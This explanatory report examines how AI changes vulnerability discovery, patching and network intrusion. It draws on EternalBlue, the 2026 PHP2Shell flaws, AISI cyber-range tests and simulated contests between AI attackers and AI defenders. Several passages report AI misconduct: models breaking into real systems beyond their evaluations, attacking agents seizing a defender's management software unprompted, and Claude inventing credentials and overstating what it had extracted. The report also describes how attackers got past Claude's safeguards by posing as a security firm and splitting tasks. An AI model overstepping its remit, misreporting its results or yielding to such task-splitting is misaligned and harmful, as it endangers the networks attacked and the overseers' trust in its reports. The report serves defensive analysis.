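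China has shown that it expects companies to comply. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used free software library, to the American foundation that maintains the library. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

The rule also weakens embargoes outside China. If the maintainers of a shared library warn distributors about a flaw in confidence, any distributor that sells products in China must tell the ministry within two days, even though the patch may be weeks away. As AI increases the number of flaws reported to software makers, the ministry learns of more unfixed flaws without searching for them itself. The American process deals mainly with flaws that agencies find or buy, so it does not give the government a similar supply.

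### EternalBlue

The best-known example used to argue against stockpiling is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker take control of another machine without its user doing anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that former officials described the intelligence it brought in as extraordinary. Some had worried about what would happen if it got out.

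In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for the patched flaw, on 14 April. On 12 May ransomware called WannaCry began using the exploit to spread by itself, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

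NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started with an infected update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread inside companies' networks using two stolen NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it found on infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

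Rediscovery does not seem to have caused any of this. There is no public evidence that anyone else found the flaw behind EternalBlue during the years the NSA kept it secret, so a low estimate of the rediscovery rate might have been correct and still led to a disastrous decision. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, but they warn against reading much into so small a sample.

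The NSA may also have lost some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group with links to China had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. One of the exploits attacked the same part of Windows as EternalBlue. Symantec thought the group had most likely observed an NSA attack and copied it. An agency that considers only rediscovery therefore underestimates the risk of keeping a flaw. AI could increase this risk too, if it helps victims reconstruct an exploit from the traces of an attack.

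In the NSA's defense, Microsoft had patched the flaw 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, and both attacks did their damage partly because so many owners had not installed the patch. Disclosure five years earlier would not have protected people who never update their machines, but it would have given everyone else years to install the patch instead of two months. Attackers would also have had to write their own exploit.

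## The race between exploiting a published flaw and fixing it

A patch such as the one Microsoft released before WannaCry protects the machines that install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In an open-source project, attackers can read the changed lines, which sometimes appear in the public code before users can install them. When the source code is secret, attackers can use tools that compare the old and new compiled programs and highlight the differences.

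Once a fix is released, an attacker has to work out which changes in the release concern security and write an exploit. The release may contain hundreds of unrelated changes. AI helps with both steps. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher might need days or weeks. These exploits give full control of a machine to somebody who already has a limited account on it, so each is only one part of a break-in.

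### What an earlier exploit is worth to attackers

The damage an exploit can do depends on how many machines still lack the fix when it appears. One can measure a flaw's *exposure* as the average number of days a machine is open to attack. This equals the share of machines still unfixed, added up over every day on which a working exploit exists.

Suppose the unfixed share halves every h days after the patch, and the first exploit appears on day T. Then

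exposure = (h ÷ 0.69) × 2^(−T/h)

If h, the time it takes to patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines, is 30 days, then half of the machines are still unpatched when an exploit appears on day 30, and the average machine is open to attack for about 22 days. If the exploit appears on day 1, 98 per cent are still unpatched, and the average machine is open to attack for 42 days. AI that writes exploits a month sooner therefore almost doubles the average exposure, even if it finds no new flaws.

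| First exploit appears | Unfixed share halves every 30 days | Every 15 days | Every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 21.6 days | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Day 7 | 36.8 days | 15.7 | 2.7 |
| Day 1 | 42.3 days | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Same day as the patch | 43.3 days | 21.6 | 7.2 |

Attackers who already have an exploit on day 1 gain very little from writing it faster, but defenders can keep gaining by patching faster. If defenders install patches twice as fast, they more than offset what attackers gain by having an exploit on day 1 instead of day 30.

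Two things can make exposure much worse. If attackers have an exploit before there is a patch, every machine is open to attack, so each day of their lead adds a full day to the average exposure. And if some machines never get the patch, their exposure never stops growing. If a tenth of machines never get it, the rest follow the 30-day pattern and the exploit appears on day 1, then within about a year that tenth will have added as much exposure as all the other machines ever will.

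The measure assumes that an exploit works on every unfixed machine and that attackers need time to reach them. A worm as fast as SQL Slammer does most of its damage immediately, so the share of machines unfixed on the first day matters more than the total in such an attack.

### How fast each side moves

Attackers were exploiting flaws faster well before AI could write exploits. Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 29 per cent of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day of publication. Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers eventually used. One case from 2025 was Citrix Bleed Two, a flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*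 describes attempts to exploit it before it was public.

Organisations have not started installing fixes faster to match. In 2024, Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of those on the American government's list of flaws under attack. The 2025 study found that, during the year, organisations completely fixed only 54 per cent of flaws in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network, and took a median of 32 days. The 30-day pattern in the example is therefore realistic, and perhaps a little optimistic.

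Governments can set deadlines, at least for their own agencies. In November 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newer flaws on its list within two weeks, and it has since set shorter limits for some, including one day for Citrix Bleed Two. But such an order does not bind a private hospital, and it can only apply once a fix exists.

### Sorting real flaws from false alarms

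Before maintainers can fix a reported flaw, they have to check that the report is genuine. AI has made reports very easy to write, including wrong ones. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg estimated that only about 5 per cent of the reports curl received described real security flaws, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, largely because of AI-written junk.

PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites, has the same problem. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), from July to mid-October the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that repeated an earlier one, described no security flaw or could not be reproduced, and it still has a backlog. Dismissing a false report with a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. This hurts defenders more than attackers, because maintainers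 have to check the false leads that everybody sends them, whereas an attacker has to check only those from its own search.

AI speeds up this work too. PHP's team uses Daybreak Red, a service OpenAI restricts to approved defenders, to test whether reported flaws can do what their finders believe and to identify reports with the same underlying cause. A person still makes every decision. The high confirmation rate for Anthropic's reviewed findings suggests that much of the burden could disappear if finders did this checking themselves. Daubois asks them to reproduce the problem and explain what an attacker would gain from it, which is the part they most often neglect.

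Some delays come from shared services. Many open-source projects rely on the code-hosting site GitHub to issue the official numbers that identify flaws, and some requests now take weeks. PHP avoids this delay by issuing its own numbers.

### Writing and testing a fix

Anthropic's figures show that flaws in open-source software are being found much faster than they are being fixed. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By late May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 per cent. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported findings of all severities, or about 12 per cent.

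These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The first includes flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, and the last includes many less serious ones, which maintainers may reasonably leave until later. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, open reports grew from a few hundred serious ones to more than 4,000 of all kinds, so maintainers were not catching up.

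AI can draft a patch in minutes, but that only helps when the right repair is obvious. In the invented image library, the repair was three lines that checked a number. Other flaws come from old design decisions that thousands of other programs now depend on. A model can propose five repairs for such a flaw, but the maintainers still have to decide which programs they are willing to break.

Testing takes longest when the maintainers cannot see everything that depends on their code. AI can write more tests and run them on many systems at once, which should catch more mistakes before release. It can't test a hospital's private software unless the hospital takes part. Even with faster testing, the hospital must still wait to install the fix until a night when it can take its scanner out of use.

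### Installing the fix automatically

If software updated itself, the patch gap could shrink from weeks to hours. Phones and browsers already update themselves, and their users rarely notice. The main objection is that a bad update then reaches everybody before anyone can stop it.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians often had to repair the crashed machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update contained instructions for recognising new kinds of attack, rather than a patch. CrowdStrike sent these instructions to all its customers at once so that it could respond quickly.

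The failure is a better argument for staged updates than for manual ones. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group first and continues only if those machines keep working. This increases exposure only modestly. Suppose attackers have an exploit on the day of the patch, and automatic updates halve the share of unpatched machines every day. The average machine is then open to attack for 1.4 days. Testing the update on a few machines for one day before sending it to the rest raises this to about 2.4 days, still far below the 43 days of the slower pattern.

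Automatic updates also require trust in whoever sends them. The Russian spies who broke into SolarWinds and the attackers behind NotPetya both delivered malicious code through a supplier's update. Trying the updates on a small test group first would not necessarily have caught either one. The SolarWinds code, for example, stayed dormant for up to two weeks. For a home computer or a small shop's website, missing a patch is probably a greater risk than receiving a malicious update. A power station that has its own engineers and keeps its control system off the internet may reasonably prefer to test each update itself.

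### Machines that cannot install it

Some devices no longer receive updates, so there is no patch to install when a flaw is published. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to remove such firewalls, routers and similar equipment over 12 to 18 months. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of most connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years, but it will do little for the devices people already own.

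Website owners can sometimes block an attack without fixing the flaw. A company such as Cloudflare, which passes on traffic for millions of websites, can filter out requests that look like a known exploit. This protects all its customers within minutes, including those with abandoned software. But an attacker may find a way to trigger the flaw that the filter does not recognise, and a machine that receives traffic directly gets no protection. AI could help more permanently by adapting an old website to a supported version of its software. Many owners put this job off for years and might do it if AI made it easier, although somebody would still have to check that the website works.

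### PHP2Shell, from a harmless bug to an emergency

All these difficulties arose together in October 2026 with two related flaws in PHP, which security companies named PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server.

The first signs had appeared two years earlier, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that the budget limited the two-month audit to the most critical parts of the code. While fixing something the auditors had found, a developer noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory after running out. According to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the team suspected an exploit might be possible but found no way to write one.

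The team considered several repairs. Each would have broken existing software, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept. The few developers who understood this part of PHP were busy with other work, and the problem seemed theoretical, so they worked on a fix on and off for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun to allow majority decisions.

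On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported that a stranger could use the memory problem to take over a server. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on 11 August, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. People had already noticed the bug, but AI helped to show that it was dangerous and that the team had therefore been wrong to delay fixing it.

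The three reports also suggest that separate teams can find the same flaw. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their finds may not have been fully independent, but Wiz found both flaws on its own. If two or three teams of defenders could do this within two weeks, a capable attacker probably could too.

Repairing the flaws then became the foundation's top priority, and its developers eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, but the release still came 71 days after the first report. The 30-day embargo that Anthropic will introduce in January 2027 would have ended long before the fix was ready, unless Anthropic had made an exception. The 60-day embargo that Project Zero will allow from February would also have ended before the release. Shorter embargoes suit flaws that can be fixed with three new lines of code, but when a flaw is at the centre of a program,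 they may force maintainers to choose between leaving a public flaw unpatched and releasing a patch that breaks things.

The argument against any embargo is an old one. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, recall that many practitioners favoured publishing flaws openly to force defenders to act, while software makers preferred to coordinate in private. The two years lost in PHP support open publication, since public pressure might have ended the team's disagreement. But after 11 August, publishing the flaw would have left much of the web without a fix for an attack that people by then knew was possible.

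### The leak

During the embargo, the PHP team shared the patch with distributors and large web hosts so that they could protect their customers as soon as the flaws became public. This greatly reduces exposure, because far fewer machines remain unfixed at publication. But each organisation that knows about the flaws may leak them. As a hypothetical example, if 50 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

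The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their official numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped others work on their own exploits. Early the next day, the software distributor Chainguard released fixed versions, which attackers could compare with the old ones while most users were still waiting for the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

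The foundation brought the release forward by one day, to 21 October, but could not move faster because it was still packaging the fix. Meanwhile, website owners who knew about the serious flaw had no patch to install, and many disconnected their sites. Some government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland did so, as did the Internet Archive (Forlini, 2026, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*). The FBI and the National Security Agency urged everyone to update. Going offline eliminates a website's exposure, but it also cuts off the site's users, as a successful attack might have done.

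### Who had the exploit first

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). But on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the patch, Amazon recorded somebody trying to exploit them on one of its honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The traffic came through a commercial anonymising service, which made Amazon suspect a real attacker rather than a researcher (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*).

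These two accounts can both be true. By 17 October, 67 days had passed since Calif's report, and nobody has published evidence of an earlier attack. An attacker could have found the flaws independently or obtained the details from one of the many people who knew them. Amazon could not tell which had happened. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, considers both possible.

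OpenAI's statement is therefore plausible, but it is hard to confirm because a careful intelligence service would have used such an exploit against a few chosen targets and avoided decoys. The statement is also more reassuring than it should be, because defenders benefit from finding a flaw first only if they can fix it and install the fix before attackers use it. In this case, at least one attacker was trying to use the flaws before most defenders knew about them.

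Further attempts reached Amazon's decoys early on 21 October, apparently from several groups. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

### Millions of attempts, few known successes

Most of these attempts seem to have failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against the company's decoys between 21 and 28 October, and only two succeeded. Both came from the same attacker on 28 October, a week after the patch. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October, but those decoys were set up to make exploitation easy.

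How quickly attackers exploit a flaw therefore depends on whether one counts attempts or only successes. The first known attempt came four days before the patch, while the first success on GreyNoise's decoys came seven days after it. Reports that attackers now exploit flaws within hours may partly reflect attempts that could never have worked. The exposure model counts only working exploits.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, there was no widespread exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws and no publicly confirmed break-in at a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew that claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

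Whittaker gives the embargo much of the credit, since it got patches to the biggest hosts while keeping the details from most attackers. Luck also helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. They may not stay that way. The security firm Trail of Bits has an exploit that its chief executive says works against ordinary servers under normal load. The firm has not released it, but others may write one like it.

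Reports of real intrusions soon followed. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and a network linked to the American government. PHP also runs inside products such as these firewalls, whose owners may not know it is there and have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote that a new exploit combining several flaws was doing severe damage to servers. The finding of no mass compromise therefore applies to late October and may not hold for later months.

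Many servers will remain open to attack for much longer because the fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and the project no longer updates older versions. An analysis by VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which showed an unsupported version. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. If they are right, most of the exposure is still to come, and patching other systems faster will not reduce it.

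Security specialists called the month "Black October", because PHP2Shell coincided with break-ins at public companies, leaks of data about schools and disruption to services that programmers use. Scribner reports that many organisations had so far avoided serious harm. OpenAI used the experience with PHP to draw up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

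A third related flaw came to light within a week of the release, and the PHP team faced a similar decision again. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the foundation said exploiting it would take "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and left the fix for a routine release. The choice was reasonable, because treating every flaw as an emergency would exhaust the people who write and install patches. But the bug the team found in 2024 had not seemed urgent either, because nobody then knew how to exploit it.

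## What happens after an attacker gets in

An exploit for a flaw such as PHP2Shell gives an attacker control of one machine, which is seldom the one the attacker wants. A web server, for example, may hold nothing worth stealing. The attacker still has to learn the layout of the network, take over more powerful accounts, move to other machines, find the valuable data, and copy or destroy it. Each step can leave traces in records of logins, running programs and network traffic.

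Once inside, an attacker has to get through every step unnoticed, while the defender needs to notice only one of them in time. This is nearly the reverse of keeping attackers out, where the defender has to guard every way in and the attacker needs only one.

### One target or a thousand

If an intrusion takes ten steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the intruder has a 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, chance of staying hidden throughout. That chance falls quickly as detection improves, to about 11 per cent when the chance of detection at each step is 20 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when it is 30 per cent.

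However, an average can hide large differences between organisations. If half of them detected 20 per cent of steps and the other half detected nothing, the average would still be 10 per cent, but 55 per cent of intrusions would stay hidden. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes such a difference between two operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's red teams, specialists who imitate attackers to test defences, broke into both and gained control of each operator's whole Windows network. One operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other operator noticed nothing.

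A criminal gang that will take any victim can make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. If its chance of success is only 0.1 per cent per target, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success across 1,000 targets (1 − 0.999^1000) and a 95 per cent chance across 3,000.

Cheap AI labour matters most for this second calculation. A skilled person who spent one working day on each target would need about four years to try 1,000 of them, whereas AI agents could try them all at once. If a successful attack brings in $50,000, an attempt with a 0.1 per cent chance of success is worth $50 on average. That would cover an AI agent that costs $10 per attempt, but not a day of skilled work.

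Lower costs help an attacker less against a single chosen target, because a cheaper intruder is no harder to notice, but they do make it easier to try again. An attacker with a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of staying hidden at least once in five attempts, provided the defender learns nothing from the attempts it catches. A defender who closes the route after each discovery can keep that chance much lower.

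### Detecting and deceiving

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), the political scientist Maschmeyer argues that AI will help defenders of important networks more than attackers, because attackers rely on deception while defenders need to detect them. Language models are good at recognising patterns and producing material similar to their training data, but they struggle to be original or cunning. They also make unpredictable mistakes, which can expose an operation.

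On this view, AI makes attackers more efficient but not more effective. They can attempt more with the same staff, but are no more likely to reach a difficult target undetected. Defenders become both more efficient and more effective, and large organisations gain most because they have the most data for AI to analyse. Maschmeyer therefore expects an "Automation Gap" that widens as the stakes rise. The argument depends on both sides adopting AI, organisations patching their flaws, and AI continuing to develop along the lines of today's language models.

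Lohn's case for defence rests on what CSET calls the "delays and frictions" that defenders can impose, for example by dividing a network into sealed-off sections or requiring a second person to approve important changes. Delay alone is less useful against AI than against people, because an agent can keep trying for days at little cost. It helps mainly when defenders use the extra time to find and remove the intruder.

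Chauvin takes the opposite view and calls live intrusion "strongly offense-dominant". Many poorly defended organisations used to be safe because skilled attackers had more profitable things to do, and AI removes that protection. Chauvin expects malicious programs to carry an AI agent that behaves like a competent, patient operator, adapting to each victim's computer and writing convincing messages to the people in its address book. This could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. Chauvin also thinks the problem could continue after attackers run out of flaws to exploit, which is plausible because an intruder can get in with a stolen password instead.

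In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier also fear that AI will tip the balance towards attackers. They argue that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it beats people in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expect agents to search for new flaws during an intrusion, whereas human attackers had to find them months ahead. Defenders might eventually respond with networks that find and repair their own flaws without waiting for the software's maker, though the three writers call this speculation.

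These positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Maschmeyer agrees that AI will give criminals a major boost against poorly defended victims. The dispute is over whether an AI intruder can cross a well-guarded network without anybody noticing.

### The British tests

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which experts arrange machines, services and flaws into a chain of attack steps. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had turned to ranges because the usual hacking puzzles were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do.

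The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy.

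| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault in the test equipment ended the only run GPT-6 Astra did not complete.

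The Zero Energy cyber range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its separate corporate, management and research sections, a special workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the range's designers had not planted any route in.

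*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Mandiant, organisations recently took about a dozen days to detect an intruder, so even the slower model would usually have finished more than a week before anyone noticed.

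However, Zero Energy had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to alerts. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. It had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

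The test does count against one part of Maschmeyer's argument, the idea that models mostly reproduce familiar attacks. Zorz quotes AISI's finding that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. It also fits the prediction by Adkins, Evron and Schneier that agents would do their research during the intrusion.

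These results don't show whether the models can deceive, because a noisy intruder would have done as well as a quiet one unless it triggered the automatic protection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, offers a little evidence. The model's average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks, some of which tested evasion, so it failed at most two of the evasion tasks. But the evaluators counted a task as solved if the model succeeded once, and a real intruder often doesn't get a second chance after setting off an alarm.

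Attackers may not need the best model to get this far. In September 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), only Claude Mythos finished the attack at first, but cheap additional software then let other models match it.

### AI intrusions outside the laboratory

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to automate an entire extortion campaign. Adkins, Evron and Schneier write that the model broke into networks, collected passwords, chose which data to steal, and worked out how much money to demand.

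The espionage campaign Anthropic reported that November was the first known case of state-backed attackers automating every stage of an operation. According to Maschmeyer's summary, a Chinese government group selected about 30 targets and built a system to run Claude against them. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company and splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Most of the attacks failed, but "a small number" succeeded.

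Claude also made mistakes that a competent human spy would be unlikely to make. It sometimes invented login details, or claimed to have extracted secrets that were public. It relied almost entirely on well-known free tools, which good security software can recognise. Some researchers doubted the report because it contained no technical details that others could check.

Maschmeyer concludes that a group using this method against one particular valuable target would most likely have failed. That is right, given the low success rate, but the group had about 30 targets. If the chance of success was 10 per cent for each, to take an invented figure, the group could expect to get into three and had a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one. An unreliable method can still produce results when someone uses it many times.

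In February 2026 a small group of activists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They guided the models with more than 1,000 prompts, so people still controlled the speed of the attack. Maschmeyer points out that a month earlier another group, using human hackers, had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government. This is a good reason not to call the theft unprecedented, but it doesn't show how much the activists could have stolen without AI, which is the better measure of what AI added.

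On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions, originally made for testing defences. They run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such package was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave the agents no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

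Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the rise in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because attackers can switch to AI without carrying out more attacks in total, and they can get in through old weaknesses instead of the new ones.

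In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security evaluations, though nobody intended them to. They mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

We know of all these cases because somebody noticed them, so they overrepresent careless intruders. Maschmeyer suggests that the absence of major AI-powered attacks between states could result from better defences. It could also mean that states have been cautious or that some attacks remain hidden.

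### Defenders who use AI

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways AI can help defenders: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and responding automatically. Measured gains are less common, and the most detailed measurements come from simulations.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI defenders. The defenders ran either the same model or a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. On the last two networks in the table below, the defender knew the layout, had administrators' passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

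| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, best arrangement | 6 of 6 targets taken | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, best arrangement | 20 of 30 targets taken | 0 | 0 |
| Company of about 20 machines | 11 machines taken in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines taken in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

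The researchers summarise this as a fall in the attacker's success from 41–100 per cent to 0–55 per cent. Those figures exclude the weaker defences. When a single agent guarded one of the 30 machines, the attacker took 18 to 21 targets, about as many as with no defender. In the complete defence of the same network, the defenders made every server unreachable, which at a real company would stop the business as well as the attack.

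The result for the two linked organisations is also less clear than it looks. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole network, while the contests with a defender lasted less than seven hours. The attacker took only three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the intruder after 32 minutes and contained it after 48 minutes. The smaller model mostly looked in the wrong places, and it was strong passwords and other existing protections that held the attacker back.

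In the company network, the smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed to change the passwords that mattered and later locked itself out of its own machine. Claude Opus 4.6 had changed those passwords in advance and tripled the time the attacker needed. This supports Lohn's point about delay. It also suggests that faster detection, which is central to Maschmeyer's argument, is of little use if the defender then responds badly.

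Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 more contests on the same two networks in a follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (2026). The attacker won all ten on the company network. On the other network, the defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all ten, though in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended. The researchers attribute the difference entirely to layout, because the second network was divided into isolated sections. Layout probably mattered a great deal, but the company network also had known passwords on important systems, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

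The same contests give mixed evidence on deception. The researchers told the attacking agents to imitate real espionage groups, some of which are known for their secrecy, but none of the agents used the usual methods of disguising traffic or removing traces. Defenders typically took between eight minutes and two hours to notice them. However, three attackers escaped detection, and in eight of the ten contests on the company network the attacker, without being told to, took over the defender's own management software, which made its commands look like routine administration.

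Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about what they let an agent do. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server may lose one victim, but a hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects a server may harm patients. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

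In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests between AI agents, defending agents patched flaws in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attacking agents gained access in 28.3 per cent. The defenders' lead disappeared when they had to keep services running and stop every intrusion.

### What a fair test would need

No published test has yet settled the dispute over well-guarded networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest because its AI defenders respond during the attack, but it includes only one or two contests for most combinations of network and defender. Its attacker was also much weaker than the models that completed Zero Energy.

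A better test would have the newest models attack and defend a network like Zero Energy, filled with ordinary users so that defenders had to tell an intruder from an employee who works late. Defenders would lose points for false alarms and interrupted services. Attackers would lose access when caught, and some would be allowed to try again. The testers would record who won and how much damage the attacker did before the defender contained the attack.

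They would also have to repeat the contest with weaker models on both sides, because an attacker's victory with the newest models would not by itself show that AI favours attack. The attacker might have won by more with the older ones. Maschmeyer's argument implies that the attacker's success rate on a well-guarded network falls as both sides' models improve, while Chauvin's suggests it rises.

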